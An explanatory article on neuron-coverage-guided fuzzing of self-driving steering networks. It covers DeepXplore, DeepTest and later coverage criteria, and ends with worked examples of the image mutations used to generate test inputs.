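# Neuron-coverage-guided fuzzing of self-driving perception networks, and its limits

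## Fuzzing, image-based driving networks and the idea of neuron coverage

Neuron-coverage-guided fuzzing is a method for testing the neural networks that cars use to interpret camera images. A test program alters a road image, for example by darkening it or adding fog, then feeds the result to the network and records which neurons activate. If the image activates neurons that no earlier test did, the program keeps it and alters it further. Testers hope that images which activate more of the network will also expose more of its errors.

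Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on many altered inputs and records those that cause failures. It was first used on ordinary software, where American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer released in 2013, has found hundreds of significant bugs in programs such as PHP and OpenSSL. The step to neural networks came in 2017, when Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* and tried it on image classifiers, malware detectors and three driving networks. An overlapping team, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), then built DeepTest, a tool for self-driving cars alone. DeepTest works more like a code fuzzer than DeepXplore does, because it reuses altered images that raise coverage as starting points for further alterations. The team reported thousands of errors in networks that had done well in a public competition.

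### The loop of a code fuzzer

A fuzzer for ordinary programs starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds. To test a graphics library, it might start with small PNG, JPG and GIF files. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it (a mutation) and runs the program on the result. The mutations are crude. *The afl-fuzz approach*, the documentation for AFL++, a successor to American Fuzzy Lop, describes flipping bits, adding or subtracting small integers from stored values, deleting or duplicating blocks of data, and splicing two inputs at an arbitrary point.

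If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for a programmer to examine. If the program finishes normally but passes through code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its pool of seeds. Otherwise it discards the input and tries another mutation. The loop has no natural end. According to the AFL++ documentation, users should expect most jobs to run for days or weeks, ideally at more than 500 executions a second.

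Keeping the inputs that reach new code makes the search far better than guessing, because it turns one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. The manual of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, another fuzzer, illustrates this with a toy program that crashes only when its input begins with the three characters "HI!". Random three-byte inputs would match them about once in 16.8 million tries. But the program checks one character at a time, so any input that starts with "H" reaches a line that other inputs miss. The fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it, with only two characters left to find. In the manual's sample run, the number of covered code blocks or edges (jumps between blocks) climbs from two to six within the first 1,700 inputs, and the crash is the next event in the log after input 1,832. Coverage is only part of the reason the crash is found so quickly, since libFuzzer by default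 also records the values that the program compares and uses them to guide its mutations.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, divide a coverage-guided fuzzer into crash handling, feedback and mutation. Fuzzing a driving network requires replacing all three. Mutation is the easiest to replace, since image-processing software can blur or darken a photograph as readily as a code fuzzer flips bits. Crash handling is harder because a network that gets a road image wrong does not crash. It returns a number that looks like any other, so the tester needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is wrong. The feedback also has to change because of how a network computes.

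### Neurons, layers and the failure of code coverage

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

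A neuron with two inputs might have the weights 2 and −3. If one image produces the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the activation is 0.4. If another image produces 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, and the activation is zero because the sum is negative. The first layer of a driving network applies this calculation to pixel values, each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. Programmers choose the number and type of layers, while training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's answers come close to the right answers in a large collection of examples.

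Image networks rely mostly on convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer has one small grid of weights, called a kernel, and applies it at every position in the image. The results form another grid, called the feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the kernel's pattern. A three-by-three-pixel kernel fits into a five-by-five-pixel image at nine positions, so its feature map has nine entries. Kernels in the early layers tend to pick out edges and colours, while those in deeper layers pick out larger things such as wheels or headlights. Coverage is counted from one number per neuron, so Tian and colleagues average each neuron's feature map.

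Some driving networks also contain recurrent layers, which feed their output back into themselves and so carry information from earlier video frames into the current prediction. The long short-term memory (LSTM) is a common type. To count neurons in these layers, Tian and colleagues unroll the loop into a sequence of copies, one per time step, and count every neuron in every copy separately.

Code coverage cannot measure any of this. An ordinary program handles different inputs by branching, so it runs one block of code for a valid file and another for a damaged one. A network has no such branches, so it runs the same lines of code whether the picture shows an empty motorway or a lorry standing across the lane. It does the same multiplications in the same order, and only the numbers differ, as they did for the neuron with the weights 2 and −3.

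Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with neuron coverage by running ten randomly chosen test images through each of their three driving networks. The images reached every line of Python code in all three. The researchers then counted a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.75 for at least one image, after rescaling each layer's activations to lie between 0 and 1 where layers differed in range. By this count, the same ten images activated 2.5, 3.1 and 3.9 per cent of the neurons. These figures are low partly because the threshold is high, and they do not show that the remaining neurons conceal errors. But because code coverage reached 100 per cent after ten images, it cannot help a fuzzer decide whether to keep an eleventh.

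The proposed substitute is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The argument for it is that a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons it feeds into, just as a line of code that never runs cannot affect a program's output. Pei and colleagues draw a toy network of eight neurons that tells cars from faces. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five neurons, so the coverage is 62.5 per cent.

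How far the analogy with code coverage holds depends on what a neuron represents. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, so activating more neurons tests more of the rules the network has learned. They add that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. Neuron coverage could also miss their own example of a hidden error, in which a network mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both highly active, which ordinary test pictures rarely cause. The measure counts neurons individually over the whole test set. If a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car had already covered the two neurons, activating both with a picture of a clown would not raise the score. Code coverage has the same weakness, since tests can run every line of a program and still miss a failure caused by an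 untested combination. The weakness matters more in a network because every output depends on a great many neurons at once.

### Where the networks sit in a driving system

A self-driving car needs much more than one network. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a driving system as a chain of four layers (of the system, not of a neural network). Sensing gathers raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception interprets the data, for instance by identifying the traffic lights ahead or predicting where a neighbouring car is heading. Planning computes a route to the destination as a series of waypoints, then adjusts it on the move to respect traffic rules and avoid obstacles. Finally, control, which *DriveFuzz* calls actuation, converts the planned path into a steering angle, a target speed and commands to the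 throttle and brake.

Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so errors pass from one layer to the next. If perception overestimates the distance to an obstacle, even a faultless planner may steer the car into it. The layers also form a loop, because control moves the car and so changes what the sensors detect next.

| Component | Layer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detector | Perception | Camera image | Position of the lane lines |
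| Object detector | Perception | Camera image, sometimes with lidar or radar data | Position and type of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects |
| Planner | Planning | Results of perception, map, destination | Path for the car |
| Controller | Control | Planned path | Steering, throttle and brake commands |
| Steering network | Perception to control, for steering only | One or more camera images | Steering angle |

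The steering network fits the scheme badly because it maps camera images directly to a steering angle, and any perception and planning the task requires happens inside the network. Tian and colleagues still place it in the car's perception module, and Kim and colleagues count both DeepXplore and DeepTest among the tests of individual layers of the driving system. That classification is fair in one respect, since both tools test a single network on images, without sensors, a planner or a vehicle.

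Lane detection, lane keeping and steering prediction are easy to confuse, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them. Lane detection is the perception task of locating the lane lines in a camera image. A detector outputs a set of positions, which a tester can compare with the lines painted on the road. Lane keeping is the driving task of holding the car within its lane over time. It also involves the planner, the controller and the car's motion, so a system can fail at it with a perfect lane detector or succeed with one that occasionally misses a line.

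A steering network follows lanes without outputting their positions. Its training data do not label those positions either. In the data that DeepXplore and DeepTest used, each image from a camera behind the windscreen is paired with the steering angle that a human driver applied at that moment. A network trained on such pairs may rely on lane lines, the kerb, the guard rail or the edge of the asphalt, and its output does not show which. If fog shifts the predicted angle by ten degrees, the tester learns that something went wrong but cannot tell from the angle whether the network lost the line. Findings about steering networks therefore need further argument before they can be applied to lane detectors.

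### Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch

The images and steering angles come from Udacity, an online education company that released recordings of real drives and ran a public competition on them. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes the challenge as predicting the steering angle from the provided images alone. Pei and colleagues used 101,396 of the images for training and 5,614 for testing. Their three driving networks were variants of DAVE-2, a network designed by the chip maker Nvidia, and had 1,560, 1,560 and 844 neurons.

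For DeepTest, Tian and colleagues picked Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in the competition. They chose these models because all three used Keras, the only programming framework that the DeepTest prototype supported.

| Network | Parts | Neurons | Input | Error reported by developers | Error measured by Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Three convolutional networks, merged by a final layer | 1,625, 3,801 and 13,473 | Differences among three consecutive images | 0.06 | 0.05 |
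| Chauffeur | One convolutional network and one LSTM | 1,427 and 513 | Single image for the convolutional network; features from the previous 100 images for the LSTM | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Epoch | One convolutional network | 2,500 | Single image | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The error in the table is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's angle and the human driver's. Epoch's developers had not published a trained version, so Tian and colleagues trained one from the published instructions. The results for Epoch come from this copy, which did somewhat worse than the original.

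All three networks output a steering angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its front wheels point. In the Udacity data, this angle never exceeds 25 degrees to either side. Tian and colleagues divide it by 25, so predictions should fall between −1 and 1. Left turns are positive in their results, so an output of 0.2 means five degrees to the left.

The networks' differences in size and input affect any coverage figure for them. Rambo's third part has more than five times as many neurons as all of Epoch, so a pooled percentage for Rambo would mostly describe that part. Epoch receives an altered image directly, while Rambo receives only the differences between that image and the neighbouring frames. If the tester alters just one frame, Chauffeur's LSTM also receives 99 unaltered ones. Tian and colleagues found that single transformations considerably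 changed which neurons were active in Chauffeur's convolutional part but barely changed which were active in the LSTM. They left this problem to later work.

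## How coverage criteria count neuron activity

Neuron coverage depends on the activation threshold and the test images, so a percentage means little without them. In Pei and colleagues' test, ten images activated less than 4 per cent of the neurons in each driving network at a threshold of 0.75. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) reports about 80 per cent coverage for a DAVE-2 network that Pei's team had released, using 5,614 Udacity test images and a threshold of 0.5. The larger test set and the lower threshold both raise coverage, but comparing the two results does not separate their effects.

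A coverage criterion is a rule that turns a network's activations on a test set into a score of how much of the network's behaviour the tests exercised. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria since 2017, and most try to fix a weakness in the original one.

### Neuron coverage and its threshold

For a test set T, a threshold t and the set N of all neurons in a network, neuron coverage (NC) is

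NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : s(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here s(n, x) is the scaled activation of neuron n for image x, and the bars give the size of a set. Once an image activates a neuron, that neuron stays covered, so the score cannot fall as the test set grows.

Tian and colleagues set t to 0.2 in all their DeepTest experiments. They scale each neuron's output using the outputs of its whole layer before comparing it with t, but they don't give the exact formula. Min-max scaling, a common method, subtracts the layer's lowest output from each output and divides the result by the gap between the highest and lowest. Under that formula, a layer of five neurons might respond to two road images as follows.

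| Neuron | Output, image 1 | Scaled | Output, image 2 | Scaled | Active at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Image 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | Both |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Both |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Image 1 |

The first image covers three of the five neurons, or 60 per cent. The second also covers three, but only neuron 1 is new, so the two images together cover four, or 80 per cent. Tian and colleagues assume that a network behaves similarly for inputs with similar neuron coverage. These two images have the same coverage but activate different neurons, so a fuzzer has to record which neurons its images have activated as well as how many.

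Moving the threshold changes the result a good deal.

| Threshold | Neurons active for image 1 | Neurons active for either image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the two images cover every neuron, so a third image could not increase coverage. Raising the threshold to 0.5 leaves three neurons uncovered. The network itself provides no basis for deciding which threshold is right.

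Scaling within the layer also makes whether a neuron counts as active depend on the outputs of the other neurons. If neuron 4 had responded to the first image with 20 instead of 5, the scaled values of neurons 3 and 5 would have dropped to 0.1 and 0.075, and both would count as inactive even though their own outputs had not changed. An image that doubled every output in the layer would leave the scaled values, and therefore the coverage, unchanged.

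For convolutional neurons, Tian and colleagues compare the average of the feature map with the threshold. A nine-entry map with a 9 in one corner and zeros elsewhere averages 1, as does a map of nine ones, so the rule cannot distinguish a strong match in one place from a weak match everywhere. Filter Coverage, a later criterion, counts a feature map as active if more than half of its entries are positive, so it would count the map of ones as active but not the other. Both criteria ignore the position of the match, which matters for a lane detector.

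In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) object to treating unrolled recurrent layers like ordinary ones, as DeepTest does. They argue that a layer in an ordinary network has a fixed role in extracting features, whereas the copies of an unrolled layer do not keep the same feature space across input sequences. In their view, criteria built for ordinary networks miss how a recurrent network changes over time.

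### Saturation

Plain neuron coverage can also stop rising long before the tests run out of new situations. Tian and colleagues ran 100 seed images through their networks, then made 7,000 altered versions and measured the coverage again.

| Network | Neurons active for 100 seeds | Neurons active after 7,000 altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 658 (46%) | 1,065 (75%) |
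| Epoch | 621 (25%) | 1,034 (41%) |
| Rambo, first part | 710 (44%) | 929 (57%) |
| Rambo, second part | 1,146 (30%) | 2,210 (58%) |
| Rambo, third part | 13,008 (97%) | 13,080 (97%) |

Neuron coverage for Rambo's third part starts at 97 per cent, and the 7,000 altered images activated only 72 more of its 13,473 neurons. A fuzzer that keeps only images that activate a new neuron would have discarded nearly all of them, including any that contained a new combination of familiar features.

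Coverage can also saturate at a low level. At a threshold of 0.5, Kim, Feldt and Yoo measured 22.14 per cent coverage for the whole of Chauffeur on its original test images. Adding 3,000 images altered with DeepTest's transformations raised coverage to 22.83 per cent, a gain of about 13 neurons. Testers cannot tell from the score whether some unusual road image could activate the remaining neurons or whether no image could. In ordinary software, a programmer can at least read an unexecuted line and work out what would make it run.

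Raising the threshold leaves more neurons to cover, but the criterion still records each neuron only as covered or not covered. Activations of 0.21 and 1 count the same if both exceed the threshold, and once one image has covered a neuron, that neuron's later activations don't affect the coverage score.

### Ranges taken from the training data

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) replaced the single threshold with a separate range for each neuron, bounded by its lowest and highest outputs on the training data. Outputs within this range form the neuron's major function region, and outputs beyond it form its corner-case regions. A full statistical distribution for every neuron would be more accurate, but the team thought it would take too much computation for networks of practical size.

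k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k sections of equal width and counts the sections that the test images reach:

KMNC(T) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose all five neurons in the example had outputs between 0 and 4 in training and k is 5, so each section is 0.8 wide. KMNC uses the raw outputs. The first image reaches one section for each of neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, but none for neuron 4, whose output of 5 is above the range. The total is then 4 of 25 sections, or 16 per cent. The second image reaches a new section for each of neurons 1, 3, 4 and 5, which brings the total to 8 of 25, or 32 per cent. Two of these new sections belong to neurons 3 and 4, which plain neuron coverage already counted as covered after the first image.

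The finer grid delays saturation considerably, partly because one image can reach at most one section per neuron, so a test set with fewer than k images can never achieve full coverage. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through two large image classifiers with k set to 10,000. Coverage could not have exceeded 50 per cent, and it reached 13.5 per cent for VGG-19 and 22.8 per cent for ResNet-50. The score for a single image gives almost no information about that image because, as Kim, Feldt and Yoo point out, every image that keeps all neurons within their ranges scores exactly 1/k, however ordinary or strange it is.

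Two further criteria cover the outputs that KMNC leaves out. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts excursions beyond either bound, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only those above the upper one:

NBC(T) = (neurons that exceed their highest training output + neurons that fall below their lowest) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = (neurons that exceed their highest training output) / |N|

In the example, only neuron 4 leaves its range, which gives an NBC of 10 per cent and a SNAC of 20 per cent. Both criteria count only outputs outside the usual range, which images unlike the training data can produce. They also depend heavily on where the bounds lie. For LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues measured an NBC of 9.1 per cent with the original bounds. When they moved each bound outward by half a standard deviation of the neuron's output, it dropped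 to 0.7 per cent. A single unusual training image could have a similar effect, because it alone can set a neuron's upper bound.

The remaining DeepGauge criteria need no training data because they compare the neurons in a layer with one another. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test image. With k set to 1, neuron 4 counts for the first image in the example and neuron 1 for the second, so the coverage is 40 per cent. The criterion does not measure how strongly neurons respond, so a layer's most active neuron counts even when the whole layer barely responds.

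Top-k neuron patterns instead counts the different combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer, taken across all layers. This addresses the concern about untested combinations more directly, but in a large network almost every image produces a unique combination. The 5,000 photographs yielded 4,999 different patterns in both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, even with k set to 1. A fuzzer using this score would keep almost every image, so the score would not help it select among them.

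The DeepGauge criteria soon became standard in fuzzers. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), for instance, introduced a fuzzer that accepts any of six coverage criteria as feedback.

### Distances and distributions

These criteria all sort activations into bins and count the bins that the tests fill. Another group of criteria measures how far the joint activations of many neurons lie from a known reference.

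The 2019 fuzzer TensorFuzz treats a layer's outputs as the coordinates of a point. Guo and colleagues explain that an input starts a new cluster if its point is further than a cut-off distance from the earlier ones, and that coverage is the number of clusters. The two images in the five-neuron example are about 5.3 apart (the square root of 28.5, the sum of the squared differences), so the second counts as new if the cut-off is 3 but not if it is 6. Unlike neuron coverage, this measure can increase when an input activates a new combination of neurons that earlier tests had activated separately. But a large change in one neuron and small changes in many can produce the same distance, and the tester still has to choose the cut-off.

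Surprise adequacy compares a test image with the training data directly. Kim, Feldt and Yoo call the list of neuron outputs for an image its activation trace, and measure how unusual this trace is among the traces from training. Their likelihood-based version places a small bell curve K on the trace of every training image and averages the curves to estimate a density f. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that density:

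f(x) = (1/M) × Σ K(trace of x − trace of training image i), summed over all M training images

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

An example with one neuron shows the difference from boundary coverage. Suppose four training images gave outputs of 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. A new output of 0 or 4 then has a surprise of 0.9, while an output of 6 has a surprise of 8.9. An output of 2 has a surprise of 8.2, because no training image gave an output near 2. NBC would count the 6, which is outside the range of the training outputs, but not the 2, which is inside it.

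Kim, Feldt and Yoo measure surprise coverage by choosing an upper limit U, dividing the values from 0 to U into equal buckets and reporting the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. They want a test set to range from familiar images to very unfamiliar ones. They set a limit because surprise has no natural maximum, and an image can be surprising simply because it is irrelevant. Among the altered images they generated for Chauffeur, those with higher surprise tended to be harder for a person to make out.

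Computing the density over all neurons was infeasible, so the researchers picked one layer per network by hand and dropped neurons whose outputs hardly varied. They also set U by hand, to 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur. The method misses any novelty that does not show up in the chosen layer.

Their distance-based version avoids the density estimate but works only for classifiers. It takes the distance from a new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, then divides it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. A high ratio means the image lies towards the edge of its class. Steering angles are continuous and have no classes, so the second distance is undefined. The researchers argue that the first distance is not informative enough alone, because a trace can be far from another training trace and still lie in a crowded region.

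The same study compared several criteria on the DAVE-2 network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo started with the 5,614 test images and added three batches of 700 images generated with DeepXplore. The first batch had one black rectangle over part of each image, the second had several, and the third had altered lighting.

| Test set (coverage in per cent) | Neuron coverage | KMNC, k = 1,000 | NBC | SNAC | Likelihood-based surprise coverage |
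|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 79.55 | 33.53 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 30.00 |
| After adding one rectangle | 80.26 | 35.15 | 5.29 | 10.58 | 42.00 |
| After adding several rectangles | 80.45 | 35.91 | 5.32 | 10.64 | 42.00 |
| After adding altered lighting | 83.14 | 37.94 | 6.60 | 13.21 | 76.00 |

Neuron coverage barely changes with the black rectangles, but SNAC rises tenfold, from 16 neurons to 165 of the network's 1,560. Several rectangles then add a single neuron, so SNAC too can saturate once one kind of disturbance has been tested. Surprise coverage does not change with the additional rectangles but rises sharply with the lighting changes.

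The NBC figures are half the SNAC figures in every row, which means that no neuron fell below its lowest training output. ReLU neurons would explain this, because their output cannot go below zero. A neuron whose output was zero for even one training image therefore cannot reach its lower corner. If all neurons are like this, NBC cannot exceed 50 per cent on any test set.

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with thresholds and buckets and measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, restate its formulas. The starting point is the covariance of two neurons, which is large and positive if their outputs rise and fall together, large and negative if they move in opposite directions, and near zero if they vary independently. The covariance of a neuron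 with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|, summed over all m² pairs of neurons i and j

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. In the five-neuron example, neuron 1 has outputs of 0 and 4, hence a variance of 4. Its covariance with neuron 4, which drops from 5 to 2, is −3. Averaging the absolute values of all 25 entries gives a score of exactly 1.

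Unlike plain neuron coverage, NLC measures how much each neuron's output varies and accounts for neurons that vary together. However, its formula can give less varied behaviour a higher score. For five neurons that each have a variance of 1, the score is 0.2 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. An NLC value also has no maximum and can fall when a tester adds images, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues criticise it partly for these reasons.

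### How the families relate

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026), a study of coverage in language models, gives a definition that fits most of these criteria. A criterion divides the network into units, calculates a value for each unit from the test set, and scores the values with a rule. For neuron coverage, the unit is a neuron, and the rule scores it 1 if its output ever passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. For NLC, the unit is a layer, and the rule measures the size of the layer's covariances.

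Guo and colleagues classify criteria for feedforward networks, which have no loops, by this choice of unit. Of the criteria they found, 33.3 per cent are neuron-wise, 27.1 per cent are layer-wise, 35.4 per cent are path-wise (following activity across several layers) and 4.2 per cent cover individual connections. Neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC and SNAC are neuron-wise, while the top-k criteria, TensorFuzz and NLC are layer-wise. The survey places surprise coverage among the path-wise criteria because a trace can span several layers, although in practice Kim, Feldt and Yoo computed the likelihood-based version on one layer at a time.

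The survey also records what each criterion requires, which matters more to a tester than the family name.

| Criterion | From the training data | Chosen by the tester | Form of the score | Usable for steering angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Nothing | Threshold | Percentage | Yes |
| KMNC | Lowest and highest output per neuron | Number of sections | Percentage | Yes |
| NBC and SNAC | Lowest and highest output per neuron | Nothing, unless the bounds are widened | Percentage | Yes |
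| Top-k neuron coverage | Nothing | k | Percentage | Yes |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Nothing | k | Count | Yes |
| TensorFuzz clusters | Training inputs, by the survey's classification | Distance | Count | Yes |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Activation traces | Layer, buckets, upper limit | Percentage | Yes |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Activation traces and classes | Buckets, upper limit | Percentage | No |
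| NLC | Can include training outputs | Nothing | Number without a maximum | Yes |

Path-wise criteria address the weakness exposed by the clown example, where each neuron's activity was familiar and only the combination was new. One group of these criteria adapts modified condition/decision coverage, a rule from ordinary software testing. Guo and colleagues describe features in one layer as the conditions and features in the next as the decisions. The tests must show that changing a condition changes the decision, and four variants specify whether a change means a switch of sign or a shift in value. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that criteria based on such relations are stronger than neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria, which consider neurons one at a time. A criterion is stronger if it requires more test cases, but those cases do not necessarily reveal more errors.

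Criteria can also be classified by how much access to the network they require. Of the criteria in the survey, 73.4 per cent are grey-box, meaning the tester can read the activations but not the weights. Another 13.9 per cent are white-box and also use weights or gradients. Weights matter because a high activation may have little influence. DeepCon, a white-box criterion, multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer. If neuron 4 in the example has a weight of 0.01, its output of 5 contributes 0.05 to the neuron it feeds. Neuron 2 never passes the 0.2 threshold, but if its weight is 3, its output of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

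The last 12.7 per cent are black-box criteria, which use only inputs and outputs. Many count classes or combinations of labels, which a steering network does not have. TISA is an exception designed for driving. It identifies the features of a test scenario that most affect safety, places the scenarios on a two-dimensional map and measures how much of the map they cover.

Few of these criteria deal with time, although a car's camera delivers a continuous stream of images. Guo and colleagues describe two exceptions relevant to driving. FalsifyAI, made for networks that control physical systems, includes a criterion that counts a neuron only if it stays active for a given duration. TESTRNN, made for LSTMs, includes one that checks whether a component's value changes by more than a threshold between adjacent time steps. If a network processes each video frame separately, neuron coverage gives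 a set of frames the same score in any order. A steering network whose neurons switch on and off from frame to frame could therefore score the same as one whose neurons change smoothly.

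## How input images are mutated

The mutations determine which images a fuzzer can make for the coverage criterion to score. A code fuzzer can change its inputs almost at random, because any program that reads files should be able to handle a damaged one. But random changes to a road image mostly produce pictures that no camera would take. Tian and colleagues argue that images that raise coverage may be of little use if they are unlikely to occur in the real world, even when they expose a fault. Their DeepTest therefore uses nine mutations that imitate real conditions. Seven are simple image operations, which the team tried at ten settings each, and the other two add fog and rain.

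| Mutation | Parameter | Values in DeepTest |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Constant added to each pixel | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | Factor that multiplies each pixel | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Translation | Shift in pixels, equal in both directions | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | Factor, equal in both directions | 1.5 to 6, in steps of 0.5 |
| Shear | Horizontal factor | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
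| Rotation | Angle | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Averaging blur | Window | 3×3, 4×4, 5×5, 6×6 |
| Gaussian blur | Window | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 |
| Median blur | Window width | 3, 5 |
| Bilateral blur | Diameter; spread in value; spread in distance | 9; 75; 75 |

### Brightness, contrast and geometry

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image is three such grids. Brightness and contrast changes apply the same formula to every pixel:

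new value = α × old value + β

Suppose a lane line has the value 200 and the asphalt around it 80, a difference of 120. Adding 50 gives 250 and 130, which brightens the picture but keeps the difference at 120. Adding 100 would give 300 and 180, but an eight-bit pixel cannot store 300. Image software normally clips it to 255, which cuts the difference to 75. Multiplying the original values by 1.2 raises the difference to 144, as a contrast change should. Multiplying them by 3.0, the top of DeepTest's range, gives 600 and 240. The 600 is clipped to 255, which leaves a difference of only 15, and the line nearly disappears.

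DeepTest adds only positive constants to pixel values and multiplies them only by factors above 1, so none of these settings darkens an image to simulate dusk, deep shadow or tunnels. MindArmour, a later fuzzer in Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore, can darken images. The sample configuration in MindSpore's *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing* includes a factor of 0.5 and a constant of −10.

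Translation, scaling, shear and rotation are affine transformations. They move pixels and leave their values alone, apart from rounding. Six numbers, arranged as a matrix with two rows of three, define the move:

x′ = a·x + b·y + c

y′ = d·x + e·y + f

Here x counts pixels from the left edge of the image and y from the top.

| Mutation | Row a, b, c | Row d, e, f | Example setting | The point (100, 50) moves to |
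|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1, 0, shift | 0, 1, shift | 50 pixels | (150, 100) |
| Scaling | factor, 0, 0 | 0, factor, 0 | 1.5 | (150, 75) |
| Shear | 1, factor, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | (75, 50) |
| Rotation | cos q, −sin q, 0 | sin q, cos q, 0 | 30 degrees | (61.6, 93.3) |

An affine transformation keeps straight lines straight, so a lane line still looks like a lane line, but its position or direction may change. A shear of −1.0 shifts each row of pixels one pixel further left than the row above it, which tilts a vertical line to 45 degrees. The correct output may change with the line, which is a particular problem in lane detection.

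Tian and colleagues use these transformations to imitate different camera perspectives and moving objects. The imitation is rough because a translation shifts everything in the picture equally, whereas when a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further than distant ones. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that the cameras of self-driving cars rarely capture anything like an affine-transformed scene.

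### Blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a combination of the pixels around it. The averaging filter takes their plain mean. Suppose the lane line is 3 pixels wide and a one-dimensional window covers 5 pixels. At the centre of the line, the window contains three line pixels and two road pixels:

(3 × 200 + 2 × 80) / 5 = 152

The contrast with the road falls from 120 to 72. The whole cross-section of the line changes as follows.

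| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After | 80 | 104 | 128 | 152 | 152 | 152 | 128 | 104 | 80 |

The blur also spreads the line over seven pixels. The largest difference between neighbouring pixels drops from 120 to 24, so the response of a kernel that detects sharp edges falls by four fifths, while the peak contrast falls by only two fifths. A 5×5 window has the same effect on a long vertical line because every row in the window is the same.

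The other three filters affect the line differently. A Gaussian filter gives more weight to pixels near the centre of the window. A median filter sorts the pixels in the window by value and takes the middle one. A bilateral filter gives less weight to pixels that are far from the central one or differ from it in value, so it smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.

| Filter | Window | Value at the centre of the line | Contrast with the road |
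|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 120 |
| Averaging | 5 pixels | 152 | 72 |
| Gaussian, weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 5 pixels | 185 | 105 |
| Median | 5 pixels | 200 | 120 |
| Bilateral, DeepTest's spreads of 75 | 9 pixels | 157 | 77 |
| Averaging, for comparison | 9 pixels | 120 | 40 |

The median filter leaves this line unchanged, because line pixels are in the majority whenever the window is centred on the line. The same filter would delete a line 2 pixels wide, because its pixels would never be in the majority. Lane lines get narrower towards the horizon in a camera image, so one median filter can preserve the near part of a line and remove the far part.

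MindArmour also offers motion blur, which averages pixels along one direction. Blurring along a lane line barely changes the line, while blurring across it gives a result similar to the averaging example.

### Noise and flipped pixels

Noise changes each pixel independently of its neighbours. DeepTest has no noise mutation, but *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), the first fuzzer to use distance-based coverage, mutates images only with white noise. It adds a separate random number to each pixel, and the user sets the variance. A second version also limits how far any pixel may move from its value in the original seed. Both versions then clip the image to the range of values in the training data.

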